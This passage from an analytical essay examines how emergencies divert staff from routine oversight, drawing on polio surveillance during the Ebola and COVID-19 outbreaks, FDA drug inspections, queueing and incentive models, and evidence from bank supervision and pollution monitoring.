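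Several other illnesses cause the same kind of paralysis as polio, so a working surveillance system keeps finding cases of paralysis even where polio has gone. In Africa, the WHO expects at least two non-polio cases a year for every 100,000 children. If the rate drops, officers are probably looking less hard. The US Coast Guard had no comparable measure for its patrols against illegal foreign fishing.

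Testing sewage and comparing viral genes can also reveal poliovirus that the search for paralysed children has missed. In 2014 Nigeria sampled sewage at 27 sites every four to five weeks, according to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) by Etsano, Gunnala and colleagues (2014). Poliovirus mutates as it spreads, so if a newly found virus differs by 1.5% or more from its closest known relative in one part of its genome, it has probably been circulating undetected.

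Oral polio vaccine can also start an outbreak. It contains live, weakened virus, which can pass from child to child where few are immune. As the virus spreads, it sometimes mutates and regains the ability to paralyse. This vaccine-derived virus now needs monitoring as much as the original "wild" virus.

### Nigeria's Ebola outbreak in 2014

Nigeria had 122 cases of wild polio in 2012. That October it opened a polio emergency centre in the capital, Abuja, where officials and international agencies worked under one manager. *The role of polio emergency operations centers* (Braka, Adamu and colleagues, 2023) describes a "war room" with maps and current performance data, and managers with the authority to act on this information at once.

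On 20 July 2014, a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. He potentially exposed 72 people at the airport and in hospital, according to the CDC report *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014). Doctors diagnosed him on 23 July. The same day, the government sent senior staff from the polio centre to Lagos to set up an Ebola centre, and the polio centre's deputy manager took charge of it.

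The WHO lent polio staff too. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) reports that all five WHO polio staff in Lagos State worked on Ebola. So did four of the eight in Rivers State, where the virus had spread to Port Harcourt. Another 25 came from states without Ebola.

Polio officers' ordinary work had prepared them well for the Ebola outbreak. They were used to searching communities for paralysed children and persuading reluctant families to provide samples. Now they had to find everyone who had been near a patient and persuade them to accept daily checks for 21 days. They also adapted the mobile-phone reporting system that the polio programme had used to track vaccination teams. More than 150 contact tracers were planned for Lagos alone. The teams made about 18,500 visits to some 890 people and lost track of only one.

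Nigeria had 20 confirmed or probable cases, and eight people died. On 20 October, three months after the traveller arrived, the WHO declared the country free of Ebola. Guinea, where the epidemic began, had more than 3,300 confirmed cases.

The polio centre was one of several reasons for the difference. Doctors in Lagos isolated the first patient when they suspected Ebola, and a local hospital could test for it. Nigeria also had only one imported case to deal with, whereas Ebola had spread in Guinea for months before anyone confirmed it. Most of the people who credit the polio programme worked for organisations that ran the response, though their reports are not purely favourable. Shuaib and colleagues record that money arrived slowly and that the isolation ward opened late because few health workers would staff it. Given those delays, a trained management team that was ready within days must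 have been valuable.

By the standard measures, polio surveillance did not weaken while the staff were away. The rate of non-polio paralysis rose from 12.1 per 100,000 children in 2013 to an annual rate of 14.4 in the first nine months of 2014, according to Etsano and colleagues. The share of cases with adequate stool samples rose from 96.9% to 98.8%. Only one child developed wild polio between June and September, the main transmission season, compared with 24 in the same months of 2013. *Tracking Progress Toward Polio Eradication*, a CDC report from April 2015, confirms that Nigeria met its main full-year surveillance targets for 2014.

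These national figures could hide a local gap in Lagos or Port Harcourt. They also measure how thoroughly people searched, so they cannot rule out missed cases. Two of the six wild viruses found in Nigeria by September 2014 were different enough from known strains to suggest earlier undetected spread. In 2016, after more than a year without a reported case, officials found four children with wild polio in the north-eastern state of Borno. Braka and colleagues explain that the Boko Haram insurgency had kept the programme out of those areas for three or four years. If so, the gap opened before the Ebola outbreak, and the loan of staff is unlikely to have caused it.

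Vaccine-derived polio cases rose from four in 2013 to 21 by September 2014. Etsano and colleagues attribute this to the programme's choice of vaccine. The programme had mostly used one that worked better against wild polio but gave no protection against type 2, the strain behind these cases.

Of the historical cases, Nigeria offers the strongest evidence that diversion can succeed. The emergency ended quickly, and independent measures of the polio work held up. The 34 WHO staff on loan were a tiny part of a programme with thousands of field workers, and most came from states that Ebola had not reached. The northern states with the most polio kept their own emergency centres. Nigeria was already reporting paralysis cases at six times the WHO minimum rate, so surveillance could decline and still meet the standard.

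### Guinea and Liberia

Ebola damaged polio surveillance far more where the disease spread widely. The table compares rates of non-polio paralysis. The rates for Guinea and Liberia were calculated from the case counts and populations reported by Umutesi and colleagues.

| Non-polio paralysis per 100,000 children under 15 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| Guinea | 4.8 | 3.0 |
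| Liberia | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Lofa County, the centre of Liberia's epidemic, reported no paralysed children in 2014 or 2015, after reporting seven in the previous two years. In Guinea, the national rate stayed above the target of two. But nobody collected stool samples from paralysed children between October 2014 and March 2015, according to Fernandez-Garcia, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Vaccine-Derived Polioviruses during Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak, Guinea, 2014–2015*.

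That gap mattered because a four-year-old boy in eastern Guinea had developed paralysis on 30 August 2014, and tests found vaccine-derived polio. Such a case would normally prompt an intensive search for other cases and a vaccination campaign. The search was incomplete, and the campaign did not begin until September 2015, after a laboratory had identified the virus in another child, who had gone to Mali for treatment. By the end of 2015, seven more children had paralysis from viruses related to the boy's.

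Fernandez-Garcia and colleagues blame the transfer of public health resources to Ebola for disrupting vaccination and surveillance and so allowing poliovirus to spread. Their genetic analysis indicates that the vaccine virus that gave rise to the outbreak probably entered the population around April 2013, eight months before the Ebola epidemic began. Guinea's vaccination coverage was already falling, from 56% in 2012 to 49% in 2013. The outbreak might therefore have started even without the diversion of resources, but Guinea would have had a much better chance of stopping it early.

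Besides the transfer of staff, polio surveillance suffered because couriers were unwilling to carry stool that might contain Ebola and laboratories lacked safe procedures for testing it. Some samples from paralysed children were destroyed. Across Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, 513 health workers died of Ebola. More surveillance officers would have helped in Liberia, where the existing officers worked only on Ebola, but they could not have solved the shipping problem. Clarke, Blidi and colleagues (2019), in *Strengthening acute flaccid paralysis surveillance post Ebola virus disease outbreak*, list both causes for Liberia but do not estimate how much each contributed.

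In its *Tenth Report* (2014), the Independent Monitoring Board of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative warned that polio could return to the countries affected by Ebola and would probably spread undetected. The board still held that nothing, including polio eradication, should detract from the fight against Ebola. The WHO's African office was struggling to handle Ebola in West Africa and polio in Central Africa at the same time, so the board proposed that WHO headquarters take over the polio outbreak.

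Guinea recovered once it restored resources to polio control. It vaccinated millions of children in repeated campaigns, and reports of paralysis rose from 113 in 2015 to 1,298 in 2016. No sample from 2016 contained vaccine-derived poliovirus.

### The polio network and COVID-19

The second loan of staff and equipment was far larger. On 24 March 2020 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the WHO, UNICEF and the CDC, suspended all its mass vaccination campaigns because vaccinators going from house to house could have spread the new virus. GPEI wanted surveillance to continue, but it also offered its staff and equipment to the COVID-19 response for four to six months, according to its *Call to action to support COVID-19 response*. Because vaccination is not a form of oversight, pausing it could do a different kind of harm from lending out surveillance staff.

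GPEI's *COVID-19 vaccination efforts prove value of polio network for resilient health systems* reports that more than 5,900 polio staff in 20 priority countries supported the early COVID-19 response. In Africa, a network of 16 polio laboratories used half its capacity to run hundreds of COVID-19 tests a day, according to a WHO announcement in Modern Ghana, *Polio Eradication Expertise Backs Africa’s COVID-19 Response* (2020). These figures measure how much help countries received, but not how many infections or deaths it prevented.

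A CDC report by Zomahoun, Burman and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of COVID-19 Pandemic on Global Poliovirus Surveillance*, measured the change in surveillance.

| January to September | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of paralysis reported | 81,439 | 54,631 | −33% |
| Human samples tested | 167,056 | 108,699 | −35% |
| Sewage samples tested | 11,234 | 7,853 | −30% |
| Average days for second stool sample to reach a laboratory | 5.4 | 9.2 | +70% |

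The surveillance that mattered most for polio declined by less than the headline figure. India, which had already eliminated polio, accounts for more than 60% of the lost paralysis reports. Outside India, reports fell by 20%. They fell by 13% in the WHO's African region and by 20% in Pakistan, one of the two countries where wild polio was still spreading. Reports rose in 29 countries, most of all in Burkina Faso, where they nearly tripled.

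It is hard to say how much of the decline came from lending out staff. Surveillance officers in several countries spent time on COVID-19 that they would have spent on polio, and some laboratories assigned polio staff to COVID-19 tests. But travel restrictions also kept officers at home and held up samples, and by June more than 850 human samples were in storage awaiting shipment. Indonesia suspended its search for paralysis cases at the start of the pandemic for safety reasons, rather than diverting resources from it. Its rate of non-polio paralysis fell from 2.27 to 0.64, according to *Maintaining Polio-Free Status in Indonesia During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

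Some of the change had nothing to do with the pandemic. Polio workers in the Central African Republic went on strike in March 2020, and Angola had transport problems. Zomahoun and colleagues advise against blaming COVID-19 for any country's decline without studying that country. The number of reported paralysis cases may also have been a less reliable measure of surveillance than usual. Lockdowns could have reduced other infections that cause paralysis, and frightened parents may have avoided clinics, so reports might have fallen even where officers worked as hard as before.

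Officers still collected two stool samples from 95.1% of the children they knew about, almost the same share as in 2019. Apparently, officers learned of fewer paralysed children and samples moved more slowly, but the investigations were about as thorough as before. Because of shipping delays, Sudan, South Sudan and Guinea detected poliovirus late.

### What happened to polio after 2020

When GPEI recommended pausing polio vaccination, it said it expected some children to be paralyzed as a result (Downey, 2020, *GPEI recommends postponing polio eradication efforts due to COVID-19*). *Factors Affecting Vaccine Attitudes Influenced by the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that 46 polio campaigns were suspended in 38 countries. In late May, GPEI (2020) let countries use their own risk assessments to decide when to restart, and campaigns resumed in July.

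Wild polio cases in Pakistan and Afghanistan fell from 176 in 2019 to 140 in 2020, according to *Progress Toward Polio Eradication*, a CDC report from 2021. Cases in Afghanistan nearly doubled, from 29 to 56, while those in Pakistan fell from 147 to 84. Weaker surveillance could explain part of Pakistan's decline, but probably not all of it. If officers there had missed a fifth of the cases, in line with the fall in reports of paralysis, the true number would have been about 105. In August 2020, the WHO's African region was certified free of wild polio, four years after its last case.

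Vaccine-derived polio was a bigger problem. Between January 2020 and June 2021, 37 countries reported 44 outbreaks, which paralysed 1,335 children, according to Healio's *Q&A* (2021). Almost 90% of the outbreaks were of type 2. More than 150 countries had removed type 2 from their routine oral vaccine in 2016, after the wild form had died out, and children born since then had little protection against it.

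The pause made these outbreaks harder to stop. In June 2020, WHO's *Statement of the 25th Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020) noted that many areas of West Africa and Ethiopia with recent cases had not yet had a vaccination response. Four months later, WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* described rapid spread, particularly in Afghanistan, but credited the campaigns that resumed in July with preventing the exponential growth the committee had expected.

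The missed campaigns are therefore the most likely way the pandemic increased paralysis, and GPEI cancelled them mainly to avoid spreading COVID-19, not to free staff. Lending out surveillance officers may have made matters worse by delaying the discovery of outbreaks, but nobody has separated its effect from that of closed borders. Eradication was also behind schedule before 2020. According to *Complexity of options related to restarting oral poliovirus vaccine*, earlier modelling had found that GPEI would miss its target dates for stopping both wild type 1 and vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus. Diverting staff can explain only a small and uncertain share of the setbacks.

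### Drug factories without inspectors

The FDA inspects factories in the United States and abroad that make medicines for Americans. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it stopped most foreign inspections. It resumed some work in July 2020 (Axios, *Study finds sharp drop in FDA inspections since pandemic began*, 2023), but lower-priority inspections had to wait until 2022 (Sartain, *FDA inspections declined since pandemic, new study finds*).

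The economists Emily Cuddy, Yun Peng Lu and David Ridley examined drug-factory inspections from 2012 to 2022 for the journal *Health Affairs*. They found that foreign inspections were still 79% lower in 2022 than in 2019, and domestic ones 35% lower. Drug production and imports had not fallen to match. In *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, published by Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Ridley called the original decision to reduce inspections "understandable" but wanted foreign inspections to return to their earlier level.

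GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) attributes the FDA's pause in inspections to disrupted travel, so the agency did not stop because it needed its drug inspectors elsewhere. The much larger fall in inspections abroad fits that explanation, as does Cuddy and colleagues' finding that the agency's overall budget and staffing stayed steady while the resources it used per inspection rose steeply. Some of those resources went into substitutes for visits, which the FDA used to oversee factories it could not reach.

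Travel limits explain the drop in FDA drug-factory inspections in 2020 better than they explain the low number in 2022. GAO documented vacancies among the agency's drug investigators between late 2021 and mid-2024, and an agency can be short of investigators even when its total headcount is steady. The suspension of inspections seems to have caused the original drop, and a shortage of investigators may have helped prolong it.

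It is harder to establish whether drugs became less safe. When inspectors did visit, they cited factories for problems much more often than before, even though every factory had advance notice. According to The FDA Group's *New Study Finds FDA’s Inspection Pause May Have Compromised Drug Quality*, the study looked in particular at how often foreign inspections ended in the FDA's most serious category, which requires official action. Quality may well have slipped at factories that inspectors had not visited for years.

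But the FDA was also choosing its visits differently, and that alone could raise the citation rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 foreign factories have serious problems. If inspectors visit all 1,000, they cite 10%. If they can visit only 210, and use past records to find half of the bad ones, they cite 50 out of 210, or 24%. The rate more than doubles without any factory getting worse, and 50 bad factories go unnoticed. Longer or more thorough visits would raise it further. Random inspections, or laboratory tests of medicines bought from pharmacies, would separate these explanations better than the citation rate.

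Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, cautiously reported that the pause in inspections "may" have had negative consequences. But inspections can also reduce patients' access to medicines. Axios noted that some drug shortages arose because inspectors had found safety problems that took foreign factories out of production. Fewer visits might have kept a few scarce medicines on sale, but regulators would not have known how safely the manufacturers had produced them.

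### The staff cuts of 2025

Fierce Pharma's *FDA inspection operations face risk of further disruption amid mass HHS layoffs* reports that FDA inspections of drug factories had still not fully recovered by April 2025. That month, the US health department laid off about 3,500 FDA employees. Around 170 of them worked in the office that runs inspections, according to officials cited in CBS News' *FDA planning for fewer food and drug inspections due to layoffs*. The department said inspectors were unaffected and their work would continue.

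The inspectors kept their jobs but lost many of the staff who arranged their trips. The office closed its travel division, which had booked flights and found translators, so inspectors had to do more of this themselves. It also paused a trial of unannounced inspections abroad because the staff who could find translators quickly had gone. The pause mattered more because factories had known for several years when to expect a visit. Checks can fail for lack of support even when specialists are available, as happened in Guinea when no courier would carry stool samples.

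According to one of the unnamed officials, FDA leaders planned to cut routine "surveillance inspections" to protect more urgent ones. The urgent inspections were visits to companies where someone had reported a safety risk, and return visits to check that other companies had corrected earlier violations. English councils applied the same sensible triage to food inspections in 2020, but they expected their officers back after the pandemic. The FDA had made permanent cuts, and there was no emergency whose end would restore the routine visits.

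The CBS report describes a plan and does not show how many inspections the FDA later cancelled. By July, the agency had rehired some of the travel staff, but inspectors said the continuing strain had exhausted them, according to ProPublica's *US FDA Layoffs Could Compromise Safety of Medications Made at Foreign Factories* (2025). OR Manager's *FDA inspections slow as support staff layoffs strain overseas oversight* (2025) reports that current and former employees also said inspections had slowed. In October, the FDA was reportedly considering another overhaul of its inspection programme (Mezher, *This Week at FDA*, 2025).

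## How urgent work displaces routine oversight

FBI managers put terrorism leads ahead of fraud cases, and SEC supervisors put work on mutual funds ahead of work on Madoff. Either choice could be sensible on a given day, but much of the harm to routine work came from managers repeating it day after day. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to estimate how the delays grow.

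### A queue in which crisis work always comes first

In a simple model, one inspector receives crisis tasks and routine tasks at random times. Both kinds take an average time *s*, with most tasks shorter than that and a few much longer (an exponential distribution). When a crisis task arrives, the inspector immediately stops any routine task and resumes it where they left off once no crisis tasks remain.

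Crisis tasks need a fraction *a* of the inspector's time and routine tasks a fraction *b*. The inspector can keep up in the long run only if *a* + *b* is less than 1. *The M/M/1 system with priorities*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, gives a short derivation of the average time from a task's arrival to its completion:

1. Crisis tasks never wait for routine ones, so they move as if routine work did not exist. Each takes *s* / (1 − *a*) on average, and the average number unfinished is *a* / (1 − *a*).
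2. The total number of unfinished tasks does not depend on the order of work, because tasks of both kinds have the same expected time left. The total averages (*a* + *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). Subtracting the crisis tasks leaves *b* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *a* − *b*)) routine tasks.
3. Routine tasks arrive at a rate of *b* / *s*. The average number of unfinished tasks equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each task takes (Little's law), so a routine task takes *s* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *a* − *b*)).

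Suppose a task needs one week of work on average and routine work needs half the inspector's time, so *s* is 1 week and *b* is 0.5.

| Crisis load (*a*) | Slack (1 − *a* − *b*) | Average time for a crisis task | Average time for a routine task | Routine tasks unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40% | 1.1 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 1.4 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 1.4 weeks | 7.1 weeks | 3.6 |
| 0.45 | 5% | 1.8 weeks | 36 weeks | 18 |

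A manager who tracks only crisis work sees the average time rise by about five days. Even in the last row, there is less than one unfinished crisis task on average. The manager cannot tell from these figures that a routine task now takes eight months, because the formula for crisis tasks does not include the routine load. The manager might even think the office could take on more work. Raising *a* to 0.48 would add less than a day to a crisis task but lengthen a routine task to 96 weeks.

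Priority helps the people in the crisis. With *a* at 0.45, an inspector who took tasks in order of arrival would finish either kind an average of 20 weeks after it arrived. With priority, crisis tasks finish 18 weeks sooner and routine tasks 16 weeks later. Forbidding interruptions would change little. If the inspector always finished the current task before starting another, the average would be 2.7 weeks for a crisis task and 35.5 for a routine one.

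That comparison, like standard formulas, assumes that pausing or resuming a task takes no time. *Priority Scheduling in the M/G/1 with Preemption Overhead* (Ramakrishna, Peng and Scully, 2026) analyzes what happens when it does. Each interruption makes the routine task longer, so more crisis tasks arrive and interrupt it before it ends. In the last row of the table, a routine task is interrupted 0.45 times on average. If each interruption added half a working day, slack would fall from 5% to under 3%, and routine tasks would take nearly twice as long.

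The model is unrealistic in other ways too. Most routine checks follow a schedule, and many offices have several inspectors. Both would shorten the delays, although delays would still climb steeply near full capacity. The table also shows long-run averages. With only 5% slack, the backlog would take years to reach its average, so a short crisis does less damage than these figures suggest. In the model, every routine task eventually gets done. In practice, managers often cancel or waive checks, as the Navy did in Japan, so the missed work doesn't form a backlog that might alarm someone.

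The Navy's codebreakers in 1941 closely fit the model, since they worked on each day's Purple settings before the JN-25 backlog. The FBI's rule that no terrorism lead could go unaddressed also fits closely. The Madoff examination fits only up to its interruption, because nobody returned to it. The use of patrol aircraft at Hawaii does not fit, because Kimmel made a single decision about them rather than facing a stream of competing tasks.

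### When skipped work causes the next emergency

*Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) studied American manufacturers where neglected routine work caused crises, which never happens in the queue. The paper uses "firefighting" to mean the unplanned reassignment of developers to fix problems that turn up late in a new product's development.

In their model, a company launches one product a year and each product takes two years. In the first year, developers do the early work of finding out what customers need and choosing the technology. In the second, they design and test the product. The staff therefore always have one product in each stage, and when time is short, managers favour the one closest to launch. This has two effects:

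- Developers fix this year's problems, so the need for firefighting falls.
- They neglect the early work on next year's product, which then reaches the design stage with more faults and needs more firefighting.

The second effect can feed on itself. A company that completes 60% of its early work one year manages about 75% the next year and nearly all of it the year after. A company that completes 40% manages about 25% the next year, and then even less. A straight line through these two examples gives a rough version of the model:

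next year's share = 50% + 2.5 × (this year's share − 50%)

The result cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The company recovers above the tipping point of 50%, while early work gradually falls to zero below it.

With a multiplier of 2.5, each hour of early work skipped this year creates extra repairs that take 2.5 hours from early work next year. If the multiplier were below 1, the effect of any shock would shrink every year and there would be no tipping point.

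Repenning and colleagues simulated a one-year increase in workload. The company recovered from a 20% increase, but after a 25% increase, early work collapsed and never recovered, even though the workload had returned to normal. Busier companies have a higher tipping point, so a smaller shock can push them past it. In *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, which contains the formal model, Repenning concluded that companies with several projects under way are far more vulnerable to this kind of collapse than people realise.

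The evidence comes from more than five years of fieldwork. The researchers first studied attempts to improve product development at four companies, which made cars, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors and recreational products. At one company, they then examined three successive years of launches and interviewed every team that had completed a product. They saw managers take developers from later projects to rescue one that was close to launch, without changing the later projects' schedules.

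This is good evidence that firefighting spreads from one project to another. The evidence for a tipping point is weaker because the 20% and 25% figures come from the simulation, and the researchers did not measure the threshold at a real company.

An oversight body has a tipping point only if an hour of skipped checks creates more than an hour of urgent work for the same staff. Skipping an inspection of a low-risk kitchen almost never does. Missed fraud can create a lot of work, but much of it falls on victims, courts and other agencies.

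The SEC came closer to the firefighting pattern. Its neglect of market timing led to a scandal that drew examiners away from Madoff, whose fraud became a larger scandal four years later. In a smaller example from the Seventh Fleet, sailors from the damaged *Antietam* were on watch aboard the *McCain* when it collided.

But the Navy and Guinea's polio programme both restored their checks within about two years once leaders gave them time or money. The historical cases therefore give more support to the idea that neglect causes emergencies than to the idea that a temporary shock does permanent damage.

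### Work that earns credit

A senior manager told Repenning and colleagues that when someone rescues a project at the last minute, "we make a hero out of that person". *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why such rewards can harm work that nobody can measure.

One of their examples is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and has no preference about how to divide them. On a fixed fee, the builder will divide the hours as the owner asks.

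A bonus for finishing on time leads a builder to put all their effort into speed, because careful work earns nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the owner has no use for a careless job, the best bonus is zero, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

When the two tasks compete less directly, some bonus can be worthwhile. If the employer can measure the visible task exactly, the best rate is

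bonus rate = *V*ₘ − *k* × *V*ᵤ

Here *V*ₘ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *V*ᵤ is the corresponding value for the unmeasured task. The number *k* describes how strongly the tasks compete. It is 0 if working on one makes the other no more tiring, and 1 if an hour on either is equally tiring. If extra effort on either task is worth $10 an hour, the best bonus is $10 an hour when *k* is 0, $5 when *k* is 0.5, and nothing when *k* is 1.

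Inspectors rarely earn bonuses, but praise and promotion can also draw them toward urgent work. Crisis work may end in an arrest or a rescue. A routine inspection usually finds nothing, and a careless inspector could report the same result. At the FBI, agents on terrorism cases got most of the recognition, and before 1941 naval officers earned promotion through service at sea rather than codebreaking. Managers can count inspections, but inspectors can raise the count by making quick visits to easy premises.

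The argument explains less when staff are reassigned or cannot do their jobs. Councils told food officers to work on the pandemic, and FDA inspectors could not travel in 2020, however much the agency valued inspections. The argument applies better to the leaders who give the orders, because voters and superiors judge them by visible results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence also comes from other fields. For example, they cite research showing that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent agents, where they found it hard to measure each person's sales. This fits the theory, but it does not show how much oversight an agency loses by rewarding other work.

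### How many people to move

Even an agency that rewarded every task properly would have to decide how many people to move in a crisis. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) studied a similar decision at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, using records of the hours its staff spent supervising about 770 bank holding companies between 1998 and 2014. Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts has its own supervisors, who look for risky practices and can require a bank to change them.

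The researchers modelled a bank's chance of getting into trouble the following year as

probability of distress = Φ(*r* − *γ* log(*H* / *A*ᶜ))

Here *r* is the bank's own riskiness, *H* is the hours of supervision it receives, *A* is its assets, and *γ* is the effectiveness of supervision. The function Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability. The exponent *c* adjusts for the bank's size. Eisenbach and colleagues put it at about 0.6, so a bank 10% larger needs only about 6% more hours for the same effect.

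Each district has a limited number of hours, and its supervisors give every bank a weight *W* according to how much its distress would matter. The best allocation meets the same condition at every bank:

*W* × (fall in the probability of distress from one more hour) = *λ*

where *λ* is the value of an hour spent at any other bank in the district. If an hour would do more good elsewhere, supervisors should move it, and they should stop when the gains are equal. Giving crises absolute priority breaks this rule, unless the next hour of crisis work is worth more than the next hour of routine work however large the routine backlog becomes.

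Supervisors spend more time on riskier banks, so simply comparing banks by hours of supervision makes supervision look ineffective. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore used three differences in hours that had causes other than a bank's own risk. A bank received less attention when other banks in its district needed more, and the largest banks in a district received more than banks of similar size elsewhere. The third difference came from a rule that let supervisors examine some smaller banks every two years instead of every year.

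Doubling the hours lowers a bank's chance of severe stress by an estimated 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with a baseline of 5.3%. Severe stress means failure or one of the two worst supervisory ratings. At the riskiest banks, the estimated reduction is about 8 points.

The method could go wrong if its three sources of variation affected banks in some way other than by diverting oversight. A district where many banks need attention may have a weak economy, which would harm its other banks directly. But the three sources gave similar results, so a weak local economy is unlikely to explain all of them.

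After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half, but the share of hours spent on smaller banks fell by roughly half. After allowing for size and risk, Eisenbach and colleagues found that hours fell by about 20% at banks with under $10 billion in assets and rose by about 90% at larger ones. They estimate that the shift reduced distress at large banks but increased it by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier.

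They do not call the shift a mistake, because the failure of a large bank can damage the whole economy. Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), an earlier summary of the research, adds that when banks in a district got into trouble, supervisors spent fewer hours on small banks but not on large ones. The trade-off is similar to the one the FBI made when its agents left fraud work, except that these hours stayed within oversight.

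Hiring was also slow. The estimated value of an additional hour, *λ*, rose by more than 50% between 2006 and 2009 and returned to roughly its 2006 level only in 2014. Eisenbach and colleagues calculate that if the Federal Reserve had had its 2014 staff in 2007, distress would have been about 10% lower during and just after the crisis. This estimates the effect of the shortage, but it would be unfair to judge earlier staffing decisions by it, because managers did not know a crisis was coming.

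The researchers also roughly calculated whether more supervision would be worth the money. Raising the Federal Reserve's supervisory budget by 1% in 2017 would have cost $16 million, or $47 million with matching increases at two other agencies. It would have cut expected bankruptcy costs by about $270 million. But the calculation applies the average bank's reduction in risk to all bank assets. Large banks hold most of those assets, and if extra supervision reduces their risk by less than average, the benefit would be smaller.

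The Food Standards Agency's triage in 2020 was fairly close to the best allocation. The FBI applied the same logic when it raised its threshold for bank fraud, but not when it lent agents to counterterrorism with no set end date.

### Why staff do not return

Routine work left undone during a crisis still has to be done afterwards. For the inspector with 40% slack (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.5), a crisis that raises *a* to 0.7 for 26 weeks creates a backlog of about five weeks' work, which takes about 13 weeks to clear once the crisis ends. If *b* is 0.85 instead, slack is only 5%, and the same crisis creates a backlog of about 14 weeks' work, which takes more than five years to clear. The councils that lent out their food officers had almost no slack, which helps to explain why their backlog lasted so long.

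Skills can also take years to replace, as happened after the regional body that supervised thrifts in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in 1983. Thrifts, or savings and loan associations, took deposits and mainly financed homes. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) report in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* that most of the body's supervision staff quit. Only 11 moved to Dallas, and nine of those did clerical or administrative work. The relocation removed experienced supervisors suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' condition, although it was not a diversion.

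Kandrac and Schlusche reported in slides about the research that 43% of the district's examiners in 1984 were trainees, compared with 22% across all districts. Training them to the level of the departed senior examiners would have taken years, according to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left*, and hiring experienced people from another region would have left a gap there. About two years after the move, examiners from other parts of the country came to help. In six weeks, they carried out more than three times as many examinations as the district had in 1985.

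An agency that lends its staff still employs them, so it should be able to recover their skills more easily, but new budgets can prevent this. The FBI, for example, made many of its transfers permanent. Once a new unit has its own budget, returning its staff means cutting an existing programme whose managers can cite work in progress, whereas managers of the fraud squads had to argue for cases that nobody had opened.

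That argument is hard to make when the harm is difficult to see. Suppose a Federal Reserve district with 60 banks halves the hours it spends on each. On Eisenbach and colleagues' estimates, each bank's yearly chance of severe stress might rise from 5.3% to 7.3%. The district would expect 4.4 troubled banks a year instead of 3.2. But the number can easily change by one or two from year to year by chance, so managers might need many years of results to notice the increase.

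A single failure is even less informative. As Liberty Street Economics explains, a prudent bank with good supervisors can still fail through bad luck.

When agents are moved to urgent work, a fall in enforcement figures can even look like a fall in crime to someone who does not know about the transfer. Bantz (2026), in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*, reported that US fines for violations related to money laundering fell by 54% in 2025 and investigations of tax schemes fell by 63%, as the government moved agents to immigration enforcement.

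Experience does not always correct such mistakes. Repenning and colleagues cite experiments in which people managing a simulated fishery or fighting a simulated forest fire gave too much weight to quick benefits and ignored later harm. In a company constantly dealing with urgent problems, managers are also likely to blame developers for skipping early work, even though the managers took away the time for it.

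Nigeria avoided most of these problems in 2014 because its polio staff were on loan too briefly for lost skills or new budgets to do much harm.

### How people respond to less oversight

After the move to Dallas, the thrifts took more risks. Kandrac and Schlusche used difference-in-differences to compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules but had not lost their supervisors. Risky property investments, as a share of assets, rose by up to 5 percentage points more at thrifts in the Dallas district than at the others. The extra risk-taking stopped after examiners arrived from other parts of the country.

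Kandrac and Schlusche found no evidence that oil prices accounted for the difference, even though the Texas economy depended on oil and the price fell in the mid-1980s. Similar commercial banks, which had a different supervisor, did not show the same pattern.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version of the study, found that the lack of oversight also made failures more likely and more expensive, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions. Only one such move took place, so something else about the district could have contributed. Still, this is strong evidence that weaker supervision increases risk-taking.

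Predictable gaps in monitoring have a similar effect. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors operate only one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. Zou attributes this to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts.

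People who run monitors may have their own reasons to avoid bad news. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined whether air monitors shut down more often when local governments had forecast high pollution. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. A crisis could give an organisation a respectable excuse for a similar gap, although the researchers did not study this.

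People can take advantage of a lapse only if they notice it. Thrift managers could hardly miss that examiners had stopped coming, and cheque fraudsters apparently learned about the FBI's higher threshold. But a restaurant owner whose inspector is a few months late may not realise that the council has cancelled hundreds of other visits. The deterrent effect of inspections can therefore last beyond the first weeks of a diversion, then weaken as more people learn of the lapse.

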